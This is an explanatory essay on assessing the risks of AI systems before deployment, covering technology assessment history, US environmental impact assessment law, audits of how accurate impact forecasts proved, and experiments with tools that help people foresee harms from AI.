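# Risk assessment of AI systems before deployment

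## The idea of assessing a technology before it is used

A pre-deployment assessment is a structured examination of the harm an AI system may do, and of ways to reduce that harm, before the system is released or used on real people. Companies and public bodies make such assessments, and laws in several places now require them for some uses of AI. The practice is much older than AI, and so is much of the argument about whether it works.

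Suppose a town's housing office wants to buy a program that ranks applicants for subsidised flats by need. The company that built the program is the provider, and the office is the deployer, the organisation that will use it in its own work. Before anyone signs a contract, an official spends a few weeks finding out what could go wrong and reports the findings to the head of the office, who decides whether to buy.

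### The usual steps

Official schemes give the steps different names and sometimes merge two into one, but the official nearly always starts by describing the data the program reads (income, household size, medical letters), the score it produces, and what a caseworker does with the score. A program that only sorts files is different from one used to give housing to the ten highest-ranked applicants, even if the code is identical. The official then identifies whom the system affects, including applicants, people who stop applying once the form moves online, and the caseworkers.

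The official then lists possible harms and judges how likely and how severe each one is. Suppose a trial run on last year's files shows that the program misreads one posted medical letter in five. If 150 applicants send their letters by post, about 30 households will rank lower than they should, which is a serious harm for a family with a disabled child in a building without a lift. The office could have a clerk type in the posted letters. This is a mitigation, a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. If the clerk gets one letter in fifty wrong, about three households will still rank too low. The risk to those households, plus any harms nobody thought of, is the residual risk, which someone must accept or refuse.

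The release decision is whether to put the system into use, send it back for changes, or stop work on it. The last step is to plan post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring what the system does in use and acting on the result. For example, caseworkers might rescore fifty files by hand each quarter, and the office would return to the list it used before if the error rate reached a limit set in advance. An assessment that starts from the people affected rather than from the technology, and records its result in a document, is usually called an impact assessment. AI regulators borrowed this form from environmental law.

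The office has a number for misread letters only because somebody thought of testing letters. Any harm the official failed to imagine is left out of the calculation, which makes the total look better than it should.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

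The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Largely the same process makes the technology harder to control, which Collingridge called entrenchment. For example, a housing office can drop a scoring program with a phone call before it signs the contract. Three years later, the office may have reassigned half its caseworkers and thrown away the paper forms, and the social services department may have begun using the scores for something else.

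Assessment before use is an attempt to act early, while a technology is still easy to change. Nobody has experience with the technology yet, so assessors rely on trial runs, lists of possible harms and conversations with the people it would affect. Researchers have run experiments to test how well people can foresee harm this way.

Collingridge put less trust in prediction than in choosing technologies whose mistakes people can undo. He defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong, and he preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. He also valued "insensitivity to error", meaning that people find and fix a mistake quickly and end up little worse off than if they had chosen correctly. Nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle did badly on such measures because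 they had long lead times and large units, and needed a lot of capital and special infrastructure. For the housing office, the advice would be to rent the program by the month, try it in one district and keep the paper forms for a year, which it could do without knowing which harm will turn up.

Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his thought. They also find that his theory has no method for deciding in advance who counts as affected, and does not explain how those people could have any influence against more powerful interests. Anyone filling in the "who is affected" part of an assessment faces both problems.

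### Technology assessment in the US Congress

The first of two traditions behind today's practice grew out of a complaint by Senator Edward Bartlett, who told the Senate in 1963 that committees too often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give lawmakers early indications of the good and bad effects of technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. Committee chairs, the board and the office's director could all request assessments, according to a Congressional Research Service (1972) summary of the legislation.

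A 1986 study by the Office of Technology Assessment shows how the dilemma constrained its work. The study examined computer profiling by federal agencies. The Drug Enforcement Administration had profiles of likely drug offenders, the tax service had profiles of people likely to under-report income, and the FBI had profiles of violent offenders. The office expected the practice to spread and warned of privacy and constitutional problems, since profiling may lead officials to treat people differently. The warning came early in the technology's development and has held up rather well, but the agencies were already using the profiles. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the same study that federal programmes for matching computer records had tripled in five years, to cover some two billion records.

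The office could advise but not forbid. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink government. Admirers found the work balanced and authoritative. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that reports took too long for the pace of legislation, that some showed bias, that the public had too little say, and that other bodies could do the job. Congress never repealed the founding law. It has since asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to take on some of the work, and GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. A bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would make GAO's technology assessment office permanent.

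Technology assessment of this kind examines a whole technology for lawmakers, while a pre-deployment assessment examines one system in one use for whoever decides whether to release it. The narrower assessment is easier in one respect, because the assessor can run the system.

### Anticipatory governance

The second tradition came from university researchers studying nanotechnology in the 2000s. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), by the political scientist David Guston, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight about possible futures, engagement with the public, and integration, which means social scientists working alongside natural scientists during the research. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten built on anticipatory governance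 in 2013 with a framework for responsible innovation. *Responsible research and innovation*, by Stilgoe and Guston, describes the framework as asking for anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity (people examining their own assumptions) and responsiveness. Responsiveness is the demanding one because it requires being able to change course based on the results of the other three.

Anticipation here means preparing a response to each of several plausible outcomes, without claiming that any of them will occur. A prediction, by contrast, states that an outcome will happen or gives it a probability, and can be checked against events. Guston (2011), in *Anticipatory Governance*, traces the word "anticipation" to the Latin for taking possession beforehand, and so to "capable" and "capacity". Nerlich (2014), in *Anticipation and prediction*, found that market traders make much the same distinction between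 believing that something will happen and being ready for what might.

*The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (Guston, 2012) makes the case for early assessment by comparing two chemists. Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that nobody can steer science, because its results are unpredictable. He recalled a radio programme of January 1945 on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for relativity, months before the atomic bomb. Frederick Soddy, however, had been talking about atomic energy since 1903. He first hoped for limitless power and then, around the First World War, came to fear atomic weapons, all without knowing what mechanism would release the energy. His ideas were enough to start asking what to do, though they were not a forecast in Polanyi's sense. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read H. G. Wells's novel of atomic war, thought of the chain reaction and tried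 to keep it secret. Soddy's own warnings persuaded neither the public nor most scientists, and they changed very little because nobody was in a position to act on them.

An ordinary assessment mixes anticipation, which includes listing harms and planning the monitoring, with prediction, which includes judging how likely the harms are. This is safe if a poor guess about likelihood changes only the order in which the assessor deals with the harms, but not if a low guess removes a harm from the list, because then nobody monitors for it.

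In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, Guston answers critics who objected that nanotechnology was too vague to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that researchers so close to the laboratories would share the scientists' overconfidence. The first objection is much weaker for a finished AI system, but the last applies fully to an assessor employed by the system's provider.

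### Where assessment sits in oversight

Guston lists regulation, licensing, liability, testing, standards and codes of conduct among the many ways to govern a technology short of banning it. For AI systems, design rules come first, such as a law that might forbid the housing program from using any medical data. Assessment comes next, before the system is used. Once the system is running, the deployer monitors it, and outside auditors may examine it. Through incident reporting, a regulator or other offices with the same program learn of a failure. A recall takes a faulty system out of use everywhere it was deployed, and liability lets injured people claim compensation in court.

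A written assessment is useful at every later stage. Auditors can compare the system with it, and the people monitoring the system can use it as a list of what to watch. It can also be used as evidence against its owner. For example, if the housing office recorded the problem with posted letters and then did nothing about it, an applicant's lawyer could cite that record.

These tools differ in which harms they catch. Some harms fall on an individual, as when the program confuses an applicant with a namesake who owes rent and she loses a flat. She can complain or sue. Others fall on a group. If the program ranks single parents slightly too low on average, a rejected parent cannot tell from her own letter, and the pattern shows only when somebody compares many cases. Others fall on society as a whole. In its 1986 study, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that federal use of new electronic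 technologies had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974, a loss to everyone with a government record, whether or not an official ever misused theirs. Courts and complaints procedures work best for harms to individuals. For the other harms, much depends on someone having looked in advance, and at more than one case at a time.

### Four questions to put to any assessment

Two assessment schemes with the same steps can work quite differently in practice. Most of the difference is in who does the assessment, who can stop the system, who sees the result, and what checks follow.

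The main choice of assessor is between the organisation that builds or uses the system (self-assessment) and people who do not answer to it (independent review). Insiders know the system better, but Senator Bartlett's complaint applies to them. Collingridge also complained that the different sides of a controversy get unequal funding for expertise, and he worried about fields that a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling recount that the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

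The power to stop a system may belong to the assessor, a manager who wants the system, a regulator, or nobody in particular. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could only report to people who had that power. Publication matters because an unpublished assessment is criticized only by colleagues, and Collingridge listed official secrecy among the things that hide expert bias.

Later reviews check, among other things, whether the assessment took place. In the 1980s the White House budget office asked federal agencies for a detailed risk assessment of every new or modified system of personal records. GAO's *Privacy Act Implementation* looked closely at six agencies in 1986, and they could show evidence of an assessment for 1 of 27 systems.

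## Environmental impact assessment, the model for AI assessments

Most impact assessments descend from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The Act covers major projects that a federal agency builds, pays for or permits, such as dams and ski resorts. Before deciding, the agency must write a "detailed statement" of the project's environmental effects, any unavoidable damage, the alternatives, and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency that makes the decision also carries out the assessment, but must do so in public.

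### From proposal to recorded decision

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) describes one assessment from start to finish. In 1978 a company applied to the Forest Service for a permit to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State above a thinly populated valley.

An agency first decides how much study a proposal needs. GAO describes three levels. A categorical exclusion covers routine actions that normally do little harm. An environmental assessment is a shorter study that ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to go further. A full environmental impact statement, which the Forest Service prepared for Sandy Butte, is the most detailed. Full statements are well known, but Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*,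 put them at 1% of an estimated 50,000 federal decisions a year.

The next step is scoping, in which the agency decides which effects and alternatives to study. The Forest Service compared five levels of development, from no action to a 16-lift resort for 10,500 skiers. It also studied the off-site effects of the houses, cars and wood stoves that a resort would bring to the valley. The no-action option gives a baseline for comparison. In this case, the study predicted that without countermeasures, smoke and traffic would push the valley's air quality below state standards even if nobody built a resort.

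The Forest Service circulated a draft statement in 1982. The rules required it to ask for comments from other federal agencies, state and local bodies, affected tribes, the applicant and the public. More than 30,000 mule deer lived in the area most likely to be harmed, and the state's Department of Game replied that it thought the resort could reduce the herd by more than half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15%. A final statement must discuss responsible opposing views that the draft neglected, and the one released in 1984 summarised the department's view in its main text.

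The last step is a written record of what the agency chose and why. In July 1984 the regional forester approved the second-largest option, a resort for 8,200 skiers. He accepted that air quality and the deer's winter range could suffer, and told the local forest supervisor to find and carry out measures to limit the damage.

Much of this sequence came from regulations, not the statute. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote them under a 1977 executive order. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, later held that the order could not give the council power to bind other agencies, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains, and President Trump then revoked it. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal of the regulations final on 8 January. Agencies still had their own rules, many of them decades old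 and inconsistent with the Act as Congress amended it in 2023, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations Path to NEPA Reform* (2026) reports that the council has told agencies to rewrite those rules to speed up permits. Part of the procedure that AI policy copied is therefore no longer in force in the United States.

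### A duty to look

Four organisations went to court to challenge the ski resort and won on appeal. The appeals court held that the Forest Service needed a detailed mitigation plan before it issued a permit, and that it had to write a "worst case analysis" if it could not get enough information about the deer. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both holdings. It reasoned that the Act prescribes a process and leaves the result to the agency. After a proper study, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it would have wiped out the entire deer herd, because the Act "merely prohibits uninformed" action, not unwise action.

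Agencies must still discuss mitigation, but they need not adopt a mitigation plan. The discussion matters because a harm that a small payment would fix is less serious than one that vast spending would barely reduce. The council had already replaced the rule requiring worst-case analysis with one requiring a summary of the credible evidence, and the Court accepted the change because the old rule gave too much weight to speculative harms.

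Environmental impact assessment does not forbid any outcome, but the U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for requiring it. First, officials who have to consider the consequences will almost certainly decide differently some of the time. Second, publishing the assessment warns others who have power over the outcome. In the case before the Court, most of the expected damage to deer came from private building outside the national forest, which the county could restrict and the Forest Service could not. Other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act, do forbid certain outcomes.

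The developers abandoned the resort in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons (Kershner, 2011, *The U.S. Supreme Court rules that the Environmental Impact Statement*), so nobody found out whether the 15% or the 50% estimate was closer.

### What the courts check after Seven County

Lawsuits in the lower courts gave the Act much of its force. An opponent who found a serious gap in a statement could get a judge to set the approval aside until the agency filled it, and delay is expensive. By contrast, *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* records that environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen cases the Supreme Court has decided under the Act. From the other side, the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a tool for defeating projects.

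The eighteenth case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, held six public meetings, received over 1,900 comments and published more than 3,600 pages. Justice Sotomayor counted 600 pages of report, and the rest was supporting material and replies to comments. The Board estimated that the activities the line would make possible could produce up to about 0.8% of national greenhouse gas emissions. It did not fully analyse the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval largely for that reason.

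In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains the ruling. Judges must now defer substantially to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include. The agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, that it does not regulate. A deficient statement no longer stops a project unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after preparing a fuller one. The majority called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Rieders Travis, *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*).

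Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on narrower grounds. By law the Board could not refuse a railway because of what customers would ship on it, so a study of drilling could not have changed the decision. On that view, an agency must study the effects it could lawfully act on, which is a sensible test for any assessment. The majority's rule lets agencies leave out more. At Sandy Butte, for instance, the forecast loss of deer depended mainly on private development nearby, and an agency today could fairly argue for leaving much of that loss out.

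The Harvard comment objects mostly to the reasoning. The Act requires a "detailed" statement, and the justices could have decided what that word means, as they have with other vague words in statutes. Instead, they spent a few sentences classifying it as a matter for the agency. A commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) expects agencies to write far fewer full statements, although they remain free to study more than the minimum.

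### Whether the predictions came true

An impact statement is largely a set of forecasts, and a few researchers have checked them against what happened. In a 1987 audit, Culhane compared 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 US statements with the actual outcomes. Only 30% were close to the outcome without qualification. Almost as many passed mainly because their wording was too vague to be proved wrong. Outright errors were fairly uncommon, and effects that no one had forecast were rarer still, though Culhane cautioned that both the forecasts and the later data were often poor.

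*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) excluded vague forecasts, keeping only those that gave a number and could be tested against monitoring data. It then scored how close each forecast came to the actual impact. On a measure of this kind, a forecast of 44 tonnes of dust where 100 tonnes fell would score 44%, which was the average accuracy, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Accuracy averaged 33% where the damage was worse than forecast and 53% where it was as forecast or milder. Part of that gap arises because the second group includes any forecasts that were exactly right, but it is still a bad sign that the errors were large where the damage was worse than forecast.

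Buckley's 44% average measures how close the forecasts came to the actual outcomes, not the share that were correct. *Who's Assessing the Assessments* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2000) reported that the audit reviewed 181 statements and that some forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. It then likened the result to flipping a coin, which wrongly suggests that the average is the share of correct forecasts.

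The British figures look much better if predictions that could not be checked are left out. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* followed up 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents. The auditors could check 488 and judged 383 accurate or nearly so, which is 79% of those they could check and 44% of the total. Which percentage is fairer depends on how much credit an uncheckable prediction deserves.

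These studies used different measures, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. But they agree that assessors of roads, mines and dams have usually named the right kinds of harm and have been much worse at predicting how big each would be. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reaches the same conclusion: assessors rarely miss an impact, but they often over- or under-predict it, and their reports tend to play down the uncertainty. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI, because people had centuries of experience with roads and dams before anyone had to write an environmental impact statement about one.

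Promised benefits need checking too, because they help to get harmful projects approved. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia and found that the benefits came years late and fell millions short. Developers also supply figures that make their projects look better. ACF, an Australian campaign group, found in its *Emissions expose report* that one in five fossil fuel projects emitted significantly more greenhouse gas than estimated at approval, with no valid explanation.

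Such checks are rare. Before Buckley's, the British audit had covered 4 statements and the American audit 29. A consultant told Canadian Consulting Engineer that her profession uses formulas to set the distance between a waste site and the nearest homes, but seldom asks the residents about the noise and dust afterward, because most projects do not pay for it. Good monitoring data are found mainly where a permit or regulation requires them. Promises made during the process can also go unkept. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Comments Improve the Environmental Impact Statement Process* concluded that someone needed to verify whether agencies did what they had agreed to.

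### What AI assessments borrowed

AI impact assessments took their timing, format and much of their vocabulary from environmental impact assessments. They also inherited the less obvious strength of starting from the effects of a project that works as planned, such as a dam flooding a valley. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* stresses the same point about AI. Accuracy tests can reveal the false facial recognition matches that can lead to wrongful arrests, but they can't reveal whether an accurate system frightens people away from a protest.

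AI assessments did not adopt several other parts of environmental assessment, including the use of a baseline. Environmental assessors usually compare a forecast with what would happen otherwise, such as the level of a pollutant without the new factory. For the housing office's ranking program, the equivalent would be the error rate of the caseworkers who ranked applicants before, so an office that never measured that rate has no baseline.

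Most AI assessments have also lacked the public argument that environmental assessments can involve. At Sandy Butte, the Forest Service published a draft, a state department made its own estimate of the deer, and the Forest Service had to respond. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required larger companies to assess their systems but let them decide whether to show anyone else the results. Canada's government, which adopted a scored questionnaire for its own automated decisions, does publish assessments.

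The environmental model has its own weakness here, because it is designed for projects that don't change. In a case about a dam, decided alongside the ski resort case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency must update its statement for significant new information only while some major federal action remains to be taken. That rule works reasonably well for a dam, but the provider of an AI system can alter it every month after the deployer has signed off.

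### Impacts, harms and who can demand an answer

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), compared impact assessments across several fields and were concerned about the term "impact". An impact is something that institutions have agreed to measure, in a form they can compare and act on, and it stands in for the harm that people experience. A forecast of pollutant levels in a river leaves out the family that falls ill or stops swimming there. In hiring, the impact might be a difference in a program's error rates between men and women, while the harm is that a particular woman does not get the job.

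The worst example Metcalf and colleagues give is a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar. About 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused the company of playing a key part in the conflict. The consultants worked through the recognised list of human rights and reported impacts on security, privacy and expression. In one entry, they noted that the company might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report never mentioned the refugee crisis.

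The environmental record partly supports their worry. In its comment on Sandy Butte, the Department of Game wrote that local people placed great importance on the herd. It then valued the deer by hunters' spending, at $1,980 per animal killed, and predicted that businesses would lose over $3 million a year. That figure left out anyone who valued the deer for other reasons. But the audits give a reason to use measurable forecasts, since researchers could later prove those wrong but could not test the vaguer passages. A measure close to the harm is better than a distant one, but a distant one is often better than a statement of concern that no evidence could contradict.

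Their other argument concerns accountability. Drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, they define it as having to give an account of a system to a forum, meaning a body that can question the account, pass judgement and impose consequences. They argue that an assessment does not hold anyone to account without a forum that can require changes. A company that assesses itself is its own forum and gradually comes to decide what the rules mean, until the assessment shows little more than that it was done. In a companion paper, *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) add that no single design has to suit every system, so the forum can differ between fields.

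Metcalf and colleagues treat environmental law as a case where the forum exists, and write that the Act lets agencies demand changes from developers whose projects would do outsized damage. That is hard to reconcile with *Robertson*. An agency can attach conditions to a permit, but only under the law that governs the permit. At Sandy Butte the Forest Service prepared the study, made the decision and heard the first appeal. Outsiders could comment, get a printed reply and ask a judge to check the process, but they had to rely on other laws or on politics to get changes. Since *Seven County*, judges are also supposed to examine agencies' answers less closely.

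Some companies have changed their products or practices without a formal forum. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project found that commercial facial analysis systems made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found significantly less bias in the products named in the first study than in comparable products it had not named. Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military after public pressure and the assessment. Publicity can therefore partly substitute for a forum, though Metcalf and colleagues point out that such audits tend to change one company at a time. The audits also depend on outsiders being able to test the product, and nobody outside the housing office could test its ranking program.

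### Paperwork that may still be worth having

Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, gives assessments two goals in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). The first is to make developers think methodically about effects while the design is still easy to change, as Collingridge's dilemma seems to call for. The second is to record what they decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it.

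The first goal, better design, is hard to reach because only the developers know the system well enough to assess it. Any rule must therefore leave them a good deal of discretion, and the firm's habits and incentives affect how its engineers carry out the requirement. A firm that mainly wants to show compliance will write its documents for that purpose. Selbst concludes that assessments will improve design only in organisations that feel some social obligation. He still thinks they are worth requiring, because the second goal, informing the public and legislators, does not depend on the firm's motives. The public knows that AI systems can discriminate or injure, but not which design choices lead to which harms, and without that information legislators have only a partial basis for writing rules.

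He cautions that assessments will probably not be effective enough to make further regulation unnecessary, and that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately. He also warns that reformers who get only one chance to pass a law might waste it on a stopgap.

Over half a century, environmental impact statements have spread information. The Sandy Butte statement, for example, gave the state's deer estimate to all its readers, including officials with power over private land. But lessons from one project seldom reached the next, because so few people went back to compare forecasts with results. GAO could not even find readily available government-wide counts of most types of review.

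A firm's motive for doing an assessment also affects the resulting record more than Selbst allows. The Sandy Butte study forecast that development "would noticeably reduce" the number of deer, which could mean a loss of 10% or 60%. A firm that assesses its product only to satisfy a rule has every reason to be this vague, and a regulator can learn very little from even many such forecasts. Requiring a few numerical forecasts, with a date and a budget for checking them, would do more for Selbst's second goal than a longer form would.

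## Experiments on whether people can foresee harms from AI

Environmental assessors usually identify the right kinds of harm but misjudge how large each will be. Researchers studying AI have concentrated on whether people think of the harms at all. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a description of an AI system and list who might be hurt and how, with or without help. The researchers then count or grade the answers.

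Most people who build AI systems have little practice at foreseeing harms. *Farsight* (2024), a paper on a tool developed by Google researchers, quotes a participant who had "never envisioned harm before" and an engineer who used compliance checklists only when required to.

### Getting people to list more harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) breaks the task of foreseeing harms into small steps. It starts with a short description of a system, such as a program that screens job applicants, and has a language model list the people the system could affect, including the applicant, the hiring manager, the applicant's family and future applicants. It then pairs these people with ways the system can go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified person. Each pairing becomes a short story without an ending: "You are an applicant, the system wrongly judged you unqualified, and you may be harmed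 because..." Paid online workers and GPT-3, an early large language model, then write the endings.

The team did this for hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, the moderation of social media posts, and software that scans employees' messages for toxic language. The 98 workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 endings, and the researchers judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. For the message-scanning software, the workers' answers covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per affected party, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two together covered 19.2. Some of that gain comes from the combined pool having twice as many answers. A fairer test would have compared six answers from one source with a mix of three from the workers and three from GPT-3. But the answers did differ in content, with GPT-3 writing more about poor service and lost jobs or loans, and the workers more about legal trouble, damaged reputations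 and stereotyping. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-3, so the balance may have changed.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the wording of a question affects the answers. When a story mentioned money worries, both people and the model listed more financial harms. The wording of an assessment form therefore partly determines which harms people report.

Nine professionals and academics who work on responsible AI looked through the results. They found harms they believed they would have missed, but noted that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. The list to review is long, at roughly 800 entries for each system. They also disagreed about whether a developer should see the list first or only after trying to think of harms alone.

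The Google researchers tested whether such help lasts once the tool is gone. Their 42 participants, half of them software engineers, first spent ten minutes alone listing harms from an email summariser. They then listed harms from a classifier of toxic text, using one of three aids. Some used Farsight, which compares the instructions a developer is writing for a language model with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures, displays the closest reports, and generates an editable tree of possible uses, affected people and harms. Others used a simpler version without the tree, or a document that combined Microsoft's guidance on modelling harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, everyone spent ten minutes alone listing harms from an article summariser.

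People who used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and users of the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference. At first, most people began by considering technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the aids, more of them began by considering who would use the feature and for what.

It is harder to say whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of them authors of the study, scored 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters to each harm. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might harm a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored its likelihood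 as 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. Scores this inconsistent could easily hide a real change in quality. Ordinary assessments may be just as inconsistent, and when one official does all the rating, nobody sees how much a colleague would have disagreed.

Farsight offered no remedies, and it left some participants anxious about harms they could do nothing about. One worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" and that the tool might use it up.

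*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom exercise in which teams each filled in one of three prominent impact assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot, either a general one or one that held first interviews with job candidates. The exercise suggested that existing forms can prompt people to imagine harms and ways of reducing them. In *ExploreGen* (2024), Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues used a language model to generate uses of facial recognition and sort them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Across nine user studies, 25 developers and compliance specialists rated the sorting 94.5% accurate, and many of the uses were new to them. The percentage measures how far the practitioners agreed with the model about a legal category, so it is weak evidence of which uses would hurt anyone.

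### Linking harms to flaws and to past incidents

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, asked which harms people expect from each of five flaws in an AI system: training data that leaves out part of the population, a poor stand-in for what is being measured, a model too simple for the task, test data that does not match the real users, and use in a setting the system was not designed for. They wrote 40 short scenarios about hiring and diagnosis, each from the viewpoint of one affected party, such as a patient, a marginalised group of patients, the developer or the hospital.

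After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 also responded to every scenario, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. When a diagnostic model was too simple, damage to health was selected in 80% of answers from the patient's viewpoint. When a hiring system had been tested on an unsuitable group of people, lost opportunity for the applicant was selected in 72%.

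The researchers then tested whether the expected harms varied with the flaw. Of the eight combinations of field and viewpoint, only one, marginalised patient groups, showed a clear difference (p = 0.001). Four more passed only at a loose 10% threshold, which lets through about one result in ten by chance alone. Tantalaki and colleagues call these findings exploratory and note that some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios with no violence in them.

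Tantalaki and colleagues describe ECHO as participatory, and it does draw on more people than a development team would. But most of the students studied computer science or similar subjects, and they were guessing at harms to hospitals and marginalised patients. A fixed list also can't reveal harms that nobody has listed. The researchers left out harms to society because these are hard to trace to one design decision, although complaints and lawsuits also tend to miss them. ECHO is therefore better suited to sorting known harms by their likely cause than to finding new ones.

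*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts from past harms and controversies. Its system holds records of 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. It compares features such as the technology, field of use and number of users, then ranks the past incidents that seem most informative about a new product. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, the system selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simple search for similar text instead returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

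GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compared the two methods' suggestions without being told which method had produced which, and preferred those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). Some of that success was to be expected, because the researchers had trained the ranking on relevance scores from GPT-4o. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. RiskLens's win rate rose to 91.4% after the team added 13 features suggested by users, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, but by then GPT-4o was judging by criteria drawn from the same users' comments.

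In another test, the team trained the ranking on records up to October 2024 and applied it to 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o preferred its suggestions 85.3% of the time, which shows that the ranking still works on newer products. The team did not check whether those products went on to cause the harms in question, so the result does not show that the ranking can foresee harms.

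In a user study of RiskLens, 21 graduate students and researchers drew up a plan for assessing a product, used the tool, and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plan higher on all eleven measures, including clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, and people who have just worked on improving a plan will probably rate it higher even if the tool didn't help.

### Nobody has checked the lists against events

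None of these experiments tested whether the harms people listed went on to occur. The researchers counted the harms, measured their variety, asked raters or practitioners for their opinions, or had a model judge relevance. A longer list is better than none, but its length is not evidence that it includes the most important harm.

Researchers could test whether people can foresee harms by using AI systems that have already failed. Volunteers would read a description of a system as it stood before launch and list the harms they expected, and the researchers would compare these lists with what happened. Buçinca and colleagues describe a suitable case. In 2020 the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid-19 and used an algorithm to predict the grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered disproportionately. After protests the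 government withdrew the grades, which left universities with admission numbers they had not planned for. Many volunteers would probably list unfair grades, and fewer would think of the effect on universities.

Checking forecasts against recorded incidents has several problems. Volunteers may remember a famous failure, and language models will have been trained on accounts of it. The records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. And if a developer acts on a warning, the harm may never happen, so a useful forecast can look wrong.

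### Planning what to do about a harm

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) find that computer scientists tend to treat anticipation as predicting the effects of a technical system, and either give up because prediction seems impossible or stop after listing a few technical errors. Like Guston, Katzman et al. define anticipation as building the capacity to respond. They divide the work into four parts (planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation) and say that teams often overlook planning.

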